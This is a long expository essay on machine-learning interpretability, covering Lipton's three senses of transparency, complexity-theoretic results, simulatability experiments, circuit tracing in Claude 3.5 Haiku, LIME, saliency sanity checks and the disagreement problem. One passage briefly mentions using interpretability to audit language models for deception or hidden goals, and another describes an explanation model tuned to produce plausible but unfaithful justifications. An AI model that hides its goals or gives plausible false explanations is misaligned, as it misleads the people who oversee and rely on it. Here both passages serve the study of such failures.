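Lipton stands somewhere between Krishnan and her critics. In *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* he writes that researchers must "move past the word interpretable" and decide which definitions are important and which to work on. Unlike Krishnan, he expects some of those definitions to be worth keeping. The magazine article of the following year adds a complaint missing from the earlier versions. He argues there that the field has no rigorous standard for when a verbal or visual explanation is correct, and that it sometimes avoids the issue by asking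 people which explanation they prefer. He does want researchers to ask people what they need. He observes that machine-learning researchers keep saying doctors will not accept a black box, but few have asked doctors what they would accept.

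## Transparency and its three senses

Lipton wanted researchers to say which definition they meant, and he offered three definitions of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can use the input and parameters to work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand how its training procedure behaves, for example because they can prove that training converges to a unique solution. Lipton used these definitions to test whether linear models are more interpretable than deep neural networks, as many of his colleagues assumed.

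### Working through a model by hand

Three models serve as examples: a linear model with 10,000 features, a complete decision tree with 20 levels of questions, and a neural network with five inputs, three hidden units and one output. The network has 22 parameters, because each hidden unit has five weights and a constant, and the output unit has three weights and a constant.

| Model | Size | Work for one prediction |
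|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 10,001 parameters | 10,000 multiplications and 10,000 additions |
| Decision tree | 1,048,575 questions and 1,048,576 leaves | 20 comparisons |
| Neural network | 22 parameters | 18 multiplications, 18 additions and four readings from a curve |

Someone who takes ten seconds to multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total would need just over three minutes to calculate the network's output and about 28 hours to calculate the linear model's. Lipton concludes that linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, and that large ones may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

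He admits that "reasonable" time is subjective, but thinks the limits of human cognition keep the ambiguity to several orders of magnitude. But the network and the linear model in the table differ by less than three orders of magnitude in the number of multiplications, so both could qualify if the time limit were long enough.

Lipton noticed that a decision tree's size can grow much faster than the time it takes to make a prediction. He suggested that simulatability might have two subtypes, one based on the size of the model and one on the length of the calculation. A tree can be hard to simulate by the first measure and easy by the second, because adding a level to a complete binary tree doubles the number of leaves but adds only one comparison to each prediction. In a linear model, size and the length of the calculation grow together.

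Whether the length of one path or the size of the whole tree matters depends on who is asking. A patient who wants to know how the tree reached her prediction needs only the 20 answers on her path. An auditor checking whether the tree ever sends patients with asthma home might have to search a million leaves. Printed at 50 questions a page, the tree would run to about 21,000 pages.

Counting parts can also make a model look harder to understand than it is. Suppose the tree asks 20 yes-or-no questions and predicts "high risk" whenever the number of yeses is odd. It needs all its leaves, but a single sentence describes it completely. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) compares interpretability to a model's description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program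 that reproduces the model. By that measure the odd-number tree is simple. But somebody has to find the short description, and a reader with 21,000 pages of questions might never notice the pattern.

Even a short calculation can be as uninformative as a printed trace of the pneumonia network. A clerk with a calculator could get the right output from the 22-parameter network every time without knowing what the three hidden units stand for.

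### Parts that have a meaning

A model is decomposable if each of its parts has a meaning people can understand. A question in a decision tree can correspond to a plain description, such as "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150", and a weight in a linear model can be described as the strength of the association between a feature and the outcome. The inputs must be meaningful too, which excludes models with anonymous or heavily engineered features.

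Lipton warns against accepting this notion blindly, because a weight can change with the choice of features. In his example, the association between flu risk and vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the features include old age, infancy or a weak immune system. He gives no figures, but invented ones show how this happens. Suppose 800 of 1,000 old people have had the vaccine but only 200 of 1,000 young people have, and that the vaccine halves the risk of flu in both groups.

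| | Flu among vaccinated people | Flu among unvaccinated people |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 80 of 800 (10%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Young | 2 of 200 (1%) | 16 of 800 (2%) |
| Everyone | 82 of 1,000 (8.2%) | 56 of 1,000 (5.6%) |

A model that leaves out age will associate vaccination with more flu, because most vaccinated people are old. A logistic regression on these figures would give vaccination a weight of about +0.4 without age and about −0.8 with it. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox.

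Neither model contains an error. Each weight correctly describes how vaccination is associated with flu given the other features in that model, but a reader who looks up one weight will probably forget that condition. The weight's meaning depends on those features, so adding another, such as immune deficiency, might change it again. Similarly, a question near the bottom of a tree applies only to the patients whose earlier answers led there.

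### How the training behaves

Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure rather than the finished model. If we plot a linear model's error against its weights, we get a single bowl, so a program that keeps moving downhill will reach the same lowest point wherever it starts. Lipton points out that researchers can prove this even for datasets they have never seen, which gives some confidence in a system that must retrain on new data. The training methods for deep networks work very well, but he wrote that researchers did not understand how and could not guarantee in advance that the methods would work on a new problem.

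Even the 22-parameter network has no unique solution. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, reorders the parameters without changing the predictions, so three different hidden units can appear in six orders with exactly the same error. This is harmless, but training can also end at low points of the error whose predictions differ, and then the starting values help determine which model results.

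Lipton's point that training a linear model converges to a unique solution also needs a condition. If a dataset contains the same measurement twice under different names, weights of 2 and 0, of 1 and 1, or of 5 and −3 all give the same predictions, so no single set of weights minimises the error. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, restores a unique solution by splitting the weight equally between the two copies.

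A guarantee about how a model is trained doesn't show that anyone can follow the trained model. For example, a linear model fitted to 10,000 anonymous columns of numbers can be algorithmically transparent but fail the other two definitions of transparency.

### Linear models against deep networks

Linear models are commonly believed to be more interpretable than deep neural networks. Lipton calls this belief uncontroversial for algorithmic transparency, but linear models stop being simulatable when they have too many features and stop being decomposable when the features are heavily engineered.

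Lipton also thinks that developers often have to choose between these virtues. Deep networks tend to work on raw or lightly processed data, whereas a linear model often needs hand-built features to perform as well. He cites his study with Kale and Wetzel on hospital time series with missing measurements. Linear models could approach the performance of recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time, only by using hand-built features that sacrificed decomposability. One such feature might be the slope of the last six heart-rate readings, set to zero if fewer than three exist. A doctor understands heart rate but would have to think hard about what a weight on this feature means.

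This argument is only partly convincing, because it compares only the models' inputs, while Lipton's own definition of decomposability also covers parameters and calculations. A doctor may recognise the heart rate fed into a recurrent network but cannot interpret the network's weights. Neither model is fully decomposable. When the data already consist of meaningful features and a simple model predicts about as well as a complex one, as in several of Rudin's examples, nobody has to engineer features, and a small linear model is at least as transparent by all three definitions.

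But Lipton claims only that linear models are not *strictly* more interpretable, and a few cases where they are less so are enough to show that. He grants that linear models have the better record in studying the natural world, though he knows of no theoretical reason why this must be so.

### Turning the belief into a theorem

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) looked for a definition that would make such comparisons provable. They asked how much work a computer has to do to answer certain questions about a model. Their example is a journal that uses a learned model to reject papers. An author who wants an explanation might ask for the smallest change that would have led to acceptance, for a few facts that were enough for rejection whatever else the paper contained, or for the share of papers with a given property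 that the model accepts.

Here is how the questions apply to a small linear model. A lender approves an applicant if

5a + 3b + 2c + d ≥ 6

where each letter is 1 if the applicant has a certain property and 0 if not. Someone with a and b only scores 8 and gets the loan. The smallest change that would reverse the decision is a single one, since losing either property brings the score below 6. The smallest *sufficient reason* is a and b together: they guarantee approval whatever the values of c and d, and no single property does. Finally, of the eight possible kinds of applicant who have a, the model approves seven.

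With four features, anyone can check this by hand. Barceló and colleagues ask what happens as models grow. A question is tractable if the time to answer it grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. For many other questions, including those called NP-complete, nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Barceló and colleagues call one class of models "strictly more c-interpretable" than another, for a given question, if the question is in an easier complexity class for the first. Their results cover models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs.

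| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that reverses the output | Tractable | Tractable | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Tractable | Harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| Is this a sufficient reason? | Tractable | Tractable | coNP-complete |
| How many inputs with these properties get a yes? | Tractable | #P-complete | #P-complete |

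Finding a smallest sufficient reason in a linear model is easy because each feature contributes separately to the score. The computer ranks the features by how much they support the decision in this case, then takes them from the top until no values of the remaining features could change the decision. In a network, the effect of one feature depends on the others. Barceló and colleagues show that a network can reproduce any logical formula. For instance, a unit that computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. Counting the inputs a network accepts is therefore at least as hard as counting the ways to make a formula true, a standard intractable problem.

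The common belief is therefore a theorem for three of the four questions, assuming the complexity classes are different. On the fourth, linear models and networks are in the same complexity class, though Barceló and colleagues add that a computer can quickly approximate the count well for a linear model but, under standard assumptions, not for a network. Trees and linear models have no overall order, since each does better than the other on one question.

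They also proved that, among networks with limited weight precision, those with six layers are more c-interpretable than those with 36 on the smallest-change question. The proof relies on a further unproven assumption about complexity classes, and it does not show whether six layers are more c-interpretable than twelve.

The relevance of such a proof depends on its definition of interpretability, and Barceló and colleagues do not claim to have found the right one. They present their work as a study of how far a formal notion agrees with folk wisdom, and they acknowledge that their results concern the worst case and depend on the questions they picked. Their definition also compares whole classes of models as they grow, so it is of little use for judging particular models. If the 22-parameter network takes yes-or-no inputs, there are only 32 possible combinations, and a person could list the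 output for each on one sheet of paper. For a large linear model, an explanation may be quick to compute but too long for anyone to use. If the model has 10,000 equally weighted features and outputs yes whenever at least half are present, the smallest sufficient reason for a yes contains 5,000 features.

The choice of question matters even more than these results suggest. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) examines explanations of a model's behaviour over all inputs, rather than of a single decision. A *global* sufficient reason is a set of features that determines the output for every input. For linear models, finding the smallest such set is intractable, although the same task for a single decision is easy. For decision trees, the global task is easy and the local one is intractable. For networks, the global task is also easier than the local one, though still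 hard. The global task can be easier because a model has only one minimal global reason to find, while a single decision can have exponentially many minimal sufficient reasons.

A linear model can be hard to explain as a whole even when all its weights are visible. Suppose each feature is either present or absent, the weights are 6, 10, 14 and 1, and the model says yes when the score reaches 16. The feature with weight 1 can change the output only if the others add up to exactly 15. No combination of 6, 10 and 14 does, so this feature never affects a decision, even though its weight is not zero. If the threshold were 17, it would matter, because 6 and 10 make 16. With hundreds of features, checking whether some combination adds up to exactly the required total is the subset-sum problem, for which nobody knows a method that is always fast.

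Bassan and colleagues compared five kinds of question. When the questions concern a single decision, three are easier to answer for linear models than for networks, and the other two are no easier. When they concern the whole model, only one is easier for linear models, which is whether a feature is necessary to every decision. This gives Lipton's claim some mathematical support that he did not have in 2016. It also goes against the natural assumption that if each of a model's decisions is easy to explain, the whole model is too.

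Despite these results, the hard questions can still be worth asking. *ExplAIner* (2026) proposes a database-style language for asking questions about models, and accepts that such a language can reasonably express some intractable questions. The paper notes that the tree-based models in this field are often of moderate size, and that general-purpose logic solvers have successfully computed explanations for them.

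### Can people simulate a simple model?

Simulatability concerns what a person can do, not the computer's work that complexity theory measures. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested simulatability directly in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), which reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited on Mechanical Turk. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and, for ordinary apartments, the same prediction. Only the presentation of the model varied. The model used either two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or all eight, and participants saw either its weights or a black box.

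In the first two experiments, participants guessed what the model would predict before they saw its prediction. The measure was

simulation error = |model's prediction − participant's guess|

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model had the lowest error, as the researchers had expected. But those who saw the weights of the eight-feature model had the highest error, higher even than people who saw no weights. The researchers had not planned this comparison, though they found the same result in both experiments.

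Anyone who could see the eight weights could have calculated the prediction with eight multiplications and a sum. The errors suggest that many people did not, and their flat fee gave them no financial reason to. The eight-feature model is clearly simulatable by Lipton's definition, but people simulated it worse than a black box they had watched for a while. People may therefore be willing to work through far less than they are able to.

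The number of features may not be the only cause. The eight-feature model gave the total number of rooms a negative weight because it already counted bedrooms and bathrooms separately. This is the same problem as in the flu example, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the negative weight confused people or made them doubt the model.

The experiments also tested whether seeing the weights helps people notice a bad prediction. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who saw the weights gave estimates closer to this inflated price than people who saw a black box. The difference did not appear in the third experiment, in which participants had estimated every price themselves before they saw the model's prediction. It returned in the fourth, but essentially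 disappeared among people who got a message pointing out the odd combination of rooms. The researchers argue that the display of weights overloaded people and drew their attention away from the apartment.

Yet the researchers had designed that apartment by reading the weights, which showed that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. They remark that this would have been harder to discover with a black box. The visible weights therefore helped the researchers find a fault, even though they hindered people pricing an apartment. On ordinary apartments, seeing a simple model's weights did not lead people to follow it more closely, although they would have done better if they had.

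Having few features may help only with simulation. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) describes an experiment in which people tried to pick the more accurate model, and finds no evidence that the number of features affected how well they did. But the simplest explanation method in the study, based on ridge regression, produced the best results, so some kind of simplicity seems to have helped.

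### Reverse-engineering a network

The discussion so far takes the model as given, but researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to make a trained network transparent by discovering how it works. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines the field as studying the inner computations of neural networks and translating them into "human-understandable algorithms". The main goal is to find circuits, the smallest parts of a network responsible for a given task. In the odd-number tree example, this would mean finding the sentence that describes what the million leaves do.

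Researchers who look for the mechanism inside a neural network usually start with a finished network, so their results could be called post-hoc. But Lipton uses "transparency" to mean understanding the mechanism itself, and he said that his division between transparency and post-hoc explanation was not absolute. Of his three senses of transparency, these researchers mainly pursue decomposability. They study the trained network more than the guarantees on its training, and no one expects to work by hand through the calculations of a large language model, which is a network trained to predict the next piece of a text.

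A single neuron in such a network usually takes part in many unrelated functions, so it has no intuitive meaning. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) therefore studied Claude 3.5 Haiku by training a second model, whose 30 million "replacement neurons" approximately reproduce the activity of the original ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku is a language model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. Only a few replacement neurons are active at a time, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas, or words that rhyme with "it". The researchers label each one by looking at passages of text that activate it.

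For a given prompt, Lindsey and colleagues draw a graph showing which replacement neurons influence which others and the output. They remove the weaker connections and group related neurons by hand. The graph also includes error terms, which nobody can interpret, for whatever the replacement neurons fail to reproduce. Lindsey and colleagues copy the original model's attention patterns, which control how the network moves information between words, without explaining them.

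In one example, the model is prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, neurons for Dallas activate neurons for Texas, and these combine with neurons for "capital" to produce "Austin". To test whether the original model works this way, the researchers suppressed its Texas neurons and activated its California neurons, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland. The output changed to "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model uses the intermediate step, but the graph also contains a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step route is only part of how the model produces its answer.

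These findings made Claude 3.5 Haiku a little more decomposable, although none of its parameters changed. Transparency in this sense therefore depends on what people have discovered about a model as well as on the model's form. Lipton's definitions allow for this, though his examples, which are all about the size and type of models, don't show it.

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases their findings capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. This does not mean that they explained a quarter of the model. The figure is a share of prompts that they chose and judged by their own standard of satisfaction, and no one knows the total of what there is to explain.

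The forum post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes a way to group the replacement neurons with less manual work. It reports average scores of 0.53 for "replacement" and 0.83 for "completeness" for graphs of two prompts about capitals. These scores roughly measure how much of a graph's influence runs through interpretable neurons rather than error terms. They apply to one prompt at a time, and a graph can score well even if its neurons have the wrong labels.

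The graphs are not simulatable either. Lindsey and colleagues call the "massive complexity" behind even simple responses their most consistent finding, and think that only an overwhelmingly large graph could describe the mechanisms faithfully. The diagrams they publish simplify graphs that are already simplified. A description with millions of meaningful parts is decomposable but not simulatable, because it is far too long for anyone to take in.

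The circuits may also be unstable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites research in which one discovery method found markedly different circuits for the same behaviour when the researchers paraphrased the prompts. It also cites work in which an explanation seemed accurate on the data used to find it but failed on new data. A circuit may therefore reflect accidents of the examples, much as the pneumonia models reflected the practices of particular hospitals. The paper tries to guarantee that a circuit stays the same when the examples change by a limited amount, which is a more modest aim than reverse-engineering a whole network.

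Better methods may still be limited by the computational complexity that Barceló and colleagues studied. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, announced proofs that understanding circuits remains computationally hard even without the practical difficulties, and that no efficient method can reliably approximate the answer. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, extended the complexity approach to the search for circuits. As with the logic solvers, a worst-case proof does not establish how hard the problem will be for the networks that people actually train. The path from Dallas to Austin shows that some of the mechanisms in these networks can be found.

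Researchers in the field still aim to reverse-engineer networks, but they claim only limited progress. *Unboxing the Black Box* concludes that present methods contribute valuable pieces but fall short of a holistic understanding. Lindsey and colleagues aim to work out what happens inside language models, to understand them better and "assess their fitness for purpose". They hope safety auditors will one day use such methods to look for deception or hidden goals, but they caution against exaggerating how ready the methods are. An audit that found nothing wrong would be only modest evidence that a model was safe, because there is a significant chance that the method would have missed the relevant computation.

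## Post-hoc explanation and whether it is true of the model

Most methods in everyday use produce what Lipton calls post-hoc explanations, which give information about a trained model without necessarily showing how it works. This is a less ambitious goal than reverse-engineering the network. Lipton's definition doesn't require the information to be true of the model's computation, and much of the later research is about whether it is.

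### Lipton's four forms

Lipton lists text, visualisation, local explanation and explanation by example as common forms of post-hoc explanation.

To produce text explanations, developers usually train a second model to describe the first. In a system by Krening and colleagues, one model learned to play a game by reinforcement learning. Another was trained on human players' explanations to turn the first model's internal representation of the game into a sentence about strategy. A reader therefore learns what a person would probably say in that position, which may have nothing to do with the model's move. McAuley and Leskovec tied the words more closely to the prediction by fitting one model to both people's product ratings and the text of their reviews, so that the same hidden numbers represented tastes and topics. A customer can look up the most typical words for each matching topic, but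 has to guess what those words have in common.

One way to visualise what a network has learned is t-SNE, which takes the list of numbers the network uses to represent each case and plots the cases on a flat page, with similar ones close together. Mordvintsev and colleagues altered a picture step by step to increase the activity of chosen hidden units, and dog faces appeared all over it, probably because the training images included so many animals. Mahendran and Vedaldi began with random pixels and adjusted them until the network represented them almost as it represented a real photograph. This produced a close copy of the photograph even when they used the network's sixth layer. The copy shows that the layer still contains the information, but not whether the network uses it.

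A local explanation covers only one case. The usual example is a saliency map, as in the Oregon State game. For a photograph, the map highlights the pixels where a slight change would affect the output most. Lipton warns that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map. Rudin adds that a map can be uninformative even when it is correct. She shows one photograph of a dog with two maps, one for the label "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", and they look nearly the same. The maps show which part of the picture affects the output, but not what the network does with that part.

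In 1999, Caruana and colleagues proposed explaining a neural network's prediction by example, using the activity of its hidden units as coordinates to find the training cases nearest to the new one. Doctors similarly cite case studies to support a treatment. A doctor might see a tumour that the network classified as malignant beside the five tumours it represents most similarly. She learns which cases the network groups together, but the reason could be the shape of the tumours or the brand of scanner.

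### How LIME works

The best-known local method is the one DARPA used to illustrate model induction. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, call it LIME, for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. One of their examples is a classifier that sorts messages from online discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism". To explain its output for one message, LIME goes through five steps:

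1. It describes the message in parts that a person can recognise, here its words. Each word gets a 1, for "present". (For a photograph, the parts are patches of similar pixels.)
2. It makes thousands of altered copies by changing random 1s to 0s, which deletes those words.
3. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the output.
4. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original message.
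5. It fits a simple model to these outputs, and the weighting makes the fit matter most for copies close to the original.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole procedure as

ξ(x) = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

Here x is the case and f is the model being explained, so f(x) might be the probability of "Atheism". G is a family of simple models, such as linear models, and g is one member of it. π_x measures nearness to x. L measures how badly g imitates f near x, and Ω measures how complicated g is, for example by counting its non-zero weights. The result, ξ(x), is the explanation. Without Ω, the best imitation might have hundreds of weights, too many for a person to follow.

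For linear explanations, they fill in the terms as follows:

L = sum over all copies z of π_x(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

z′ is the row of 1s and 0s that describes copy z, D is a distance, and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. A copy at distance σ counts about 37% as much as the original, and one at distance 2σ only about 2%. Ribeiro and colleagues set Ω to infinity for any g with more than K words, so in practice LIME selects K words and then finds the best weights for them.

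The classifier was 94% accurate on held-out messages, but LIME gave weight to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" class. The classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3% on web pages about the same two subjects. A version trained without many of these words scored 69.0% on the web pages, although it had done worse on the held-out messages. As with the asthma rule, the model did well on the usual test by relying on an accidental pattern in the data, and here a post-hoc explanation revealed it.

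Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether LIME's explanations are true of the models it explains. They trained decision trees and logistic regressions that used at most ten features for any case, so they knew which features mattered. LIME recovered more than 90% of those features on average. This is good evidence for models of that kind, but people could have read those models without LIME.

The method's inventors acknowledge that it has limits. If a classifier labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", no patch of the picture is responsible, so an explanation made of patches can't express the reason. If f curves sharply even close to x, no linear g will fit. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the fit and showing it to the user. They consider LIME fairly robust to the randomness of its copies, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that fitting a LIME explanation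 involves sources of uncertainty that people should not overlook.

Even a perfect local fit is easy to misread. Take a model that multiplies its two features:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ × x₂

At the point (2, 1), the output is 2. Increasing x₁ by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the output, and increasing x₂ by 0.1 adds 0.2, so the local weights are 1 and 2. At (1, 2), the output is again 2, but the weights are 2 and 1. Each explanation is correct near its own point, but someone who saw only the first might conclude that x₂ is more important in general, because the explanation doesn't show that the weights change elsewhere. The linear model fitted at (2, 1) is x₁ + 2x₂ − 2. It gives 3 at (1, 2), where the true output is 2, and 13 at (5, 5), where the true output is 25.

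### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that researchers often confuse. An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind a prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because an implausible one would at least have made her suspicious.

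They argue that asking people to rate explanations can't measure faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need one. How well users perform a task with the explanations doesn't measure it either. A system could highlight random meaningful words in a text when its output is right and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking explanations and so make better decisions, even though every explanation is false.

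Tests of faithfulness therefore have to compare explanations with the model's behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg find three assumptions behind these tests. The first is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. The second is that a model treats similar inputs alike only if its reasoning about them is similar. The third is that some parts of an input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Researchers who accept the third can delete the words that an explanation ranks highest and check whether the output changes. All three assumptions are questionable. For example, a model that computes x₁ × x₂ violates the third, because the effect of each feature depends on the other. A faithful explanation may therefore fail a test because the test's assumption is wrong.

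Jacovi and Goldberg expect any explanation simpler than the model to be unfaithful somewhere. They call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for a given task and kind of input. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for answering questions.

Lipton warned that developers who optimise explanations "to placate subjective demands" could, deliberately or not, produce explanations that are merely plausible. His example was college admissions, where attributing decisions to applicants' leadership can hide discrimination.

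A computer could reproduce this. Suppose a college trains one model on its past decisions and another on the letters it sent to applicants. The first model learns the discrimination, and the second learns to write about leadership. Neither training objective penalises a false letter. If the college then adjusts the second model to get better ratings from applicants, the letters will become more convincing but no more accurate. Lipton was worried about the difference in scale, since an admissions officer can mislead only the applicants she deals with, while the program would write to everyone.

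### Two older tests of explanation methods

The best-known tests of post-hoc methods date from 2018 and 2022 and concern models that are small by present standards. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) started from the idea that a map cannot explain what a network has learned if destroying that learning leaves the map unchanged.

In one check, they took a trained image classifier and replaced its weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. After each step they made new saliency maps and compared them with the originals. In the other check, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them. It memorised more than 95% of the false labels but could only guess on new images. Its maps should therefore have differed greatly from those of a network trained on the true labels.

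The plain gradient and GradCAM passed both checks. Guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM, two popular methods that produced clear, sharp pictures, failed. In the first check, their maps did not change however many layers the researchers randomised. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines in a picture without using a trained model. People had mistaken these outlines of the input for explanations of the network because the outline of a bird looks like a good explanation for the label "bird".

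The maps from two other methods, integrated gradients and gradient times input, still looked right after many layers had been randomized, because the shape of the input dominated them. But each map also gives every pixel a sign, showing whether it counts for or against the label, and these signs became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that visual inspection is a poor guide to whether an explanation is true of the model.

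Passing the checks proves little, since any picture calculated arbitrarily from the weights would change when they do. Failing may not be conclusive either. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) describes a later version of the weight test that uses images combining several objects or parts of objects. Guided backpropagation passes this version, whose developers had argued that the original test's result depends on the kind of images used.

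In the other study, *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues examined whether different methods agree about the same prediction. They interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on one prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled a loan refusal where one explanation showed the applicant's bankruptcy counting towards the refusal and another showed it counting against the refusal.

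Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. One of their measures was

feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

They also measured how often the two lists had the same feature in the same position. For a network that classified news articles, they compared the top 11 words. For most pairs of methods, an average of about one word or fewer had the same rank in both lists (a score below 0.1). With images, the result depended on whether the methods ranked patches of pixels or single pixels. LIME and the similar method KernelSHAP ranked patches almost identically (a correlation of 0.90), while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad ranked single pixels in unrelated orders (0.001).

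Agreement looked better on the criminal-justice data, partly because of the measure. Those data had seven features and each list contained five of them, so any two lists shared at least three, and feature agreement could not fall below 0.6.

A disagreement need not mean that one of the methods has made a mistake. Here is what four of the six would report for the model x₁ × x₂ at (2, 1):

| Method | What it calculates | Result for x₁ | Result for x₂ |
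|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Effect of a tiny change | 1 | 2 |
| SmoothGrad | Average gradient over noisy copies of the input | 1 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | Gradient multiplied by the feature's value | 2 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | Average gradient on the way from zero to the input, multiplied by the feature's value | 1 | 1 |

The gradient and SmoothGrad give x₂ twice the importance of x₁, and the other two methods give them equal importance. On the criminal-justice data, Krishna and colleagues found strong agreement within each of these pairs and strong disagreement between them. All four calculations are correct, but they measure different things. The first pair measures how much the output would change if a feature changed slightly, and the second measures how much each feature contributes compared with having nothing there. A user who gets a list headed "feature importance" can't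 tell which of these it shows.

In a second study by Krishna and colleagues, 86% of responses showed data scientists either following an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or not knowing what to do when explanation methods disagreed. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods disagree less. This spares users the choice, but two methods can agree and both be misleading.

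By 2026, researchers tested faithfulness more often, but testing was still not routine. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed conference papers and found that 56% claimed to evaluate it. Of the 34 researchers and practitioners they questioned, 24 had used feature attribution, the family of methods that includes LIME and saliency maps, and they named 16 different techniques. Eighteen said they had chosen a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and only ten mentioned rigorous research behind it. Eight said they had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it.

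### Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong

Rudin argues that no explanation method can succeed completely, though the tests alone might show only that researchers need better ones. She defines an explanation, in the usual sense of the word, as a separate model that is supposed to reproduce most of what a black box does. An explanation that matched the black box perfectly would be equal to it, and nobody would need the original. So if the black box really is too complicated for people to understand, any explanation simple enough for them must be wrong somewhere.

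The earlier example of the odd-number tree fits this argument, because the sentence that describes the tree could replace it. Rudin would say the model was understandable all along.

She then considers an explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time. She argues that because users don't know when the explanation is wrong, they can't trust it or the black box. This step is less secure than the previous one. LIME fits a new model to each case, and a developer can measure how well it fits there, so users could learn where it fails. Her conclusion is stronger against a single simple model meant to cover every case.

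Rudin also points out that an explanation can reproduce a model's outputs while giving the wrong reasons for them. Suppose a black box predicts reoffending from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in her datasets, so a simple model that uses race might reproduce the predictions fairly accurately. Its explanation, that the black box predicts an arrest because the person is black, would be false. She thinks something like this happened when ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race contributed, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. COMPAS may depend on race only through age and criminal history, but outsiders cannot tell while its formula remains secret. Rudin proposes calling such simple models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

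Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong applies to those that imitate the model. It does not rule out short statements that are true but incomplete. If a lender tells an applicant that the model would have approved her with one fewer missed payment, anyone with access to the model can change that number and check. The statement is far simpler than the model but may be exactly right. Rudin would object that such statements can leave out too much to be useful, as the husky and flute maps do. That objection is fair, but it does not show that the statements are wrong.

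Jacovi and Goldberg agree with her that simplified explanations lose information, but they warn against accepting her alternative without verifying that each model called "inherently interpretable" is so. Many researchers had treated attention, the numbers a language network uses to weight the words it reads, as a built-in explanation until several studies cast doubt on its faithfulness.

### Can a false explanation still inform?

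Several philosophers reply to Rudin that science is full of useful falsehoods. Ideal gas theory treats molecules as points that do not attract each other. No gas is like that, but the theory helps people understand why a heated tyre gets harder. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, notes that science has not historically required strict fidelity to the truth, and proposes separating such idealisations from explanations that deceive. *Understanding Idealization and Explainable AI* argues that LIME works much like an idealised scientific model.

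The ideal gas law shows that a simplified explanation can be useful even though it is false. But physicists know when the law is a bad approximation, for example at very high pressure. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) similarly argues that a simplified explanation can give insight as long as people remain aware of where and how it departs from the model. LIME could meet this condition if it reported its fit to the model alongside its weights. Most of the data scientists Krishna and colleagues studied did not meet it, since they could not say why two methods gave different explanations.

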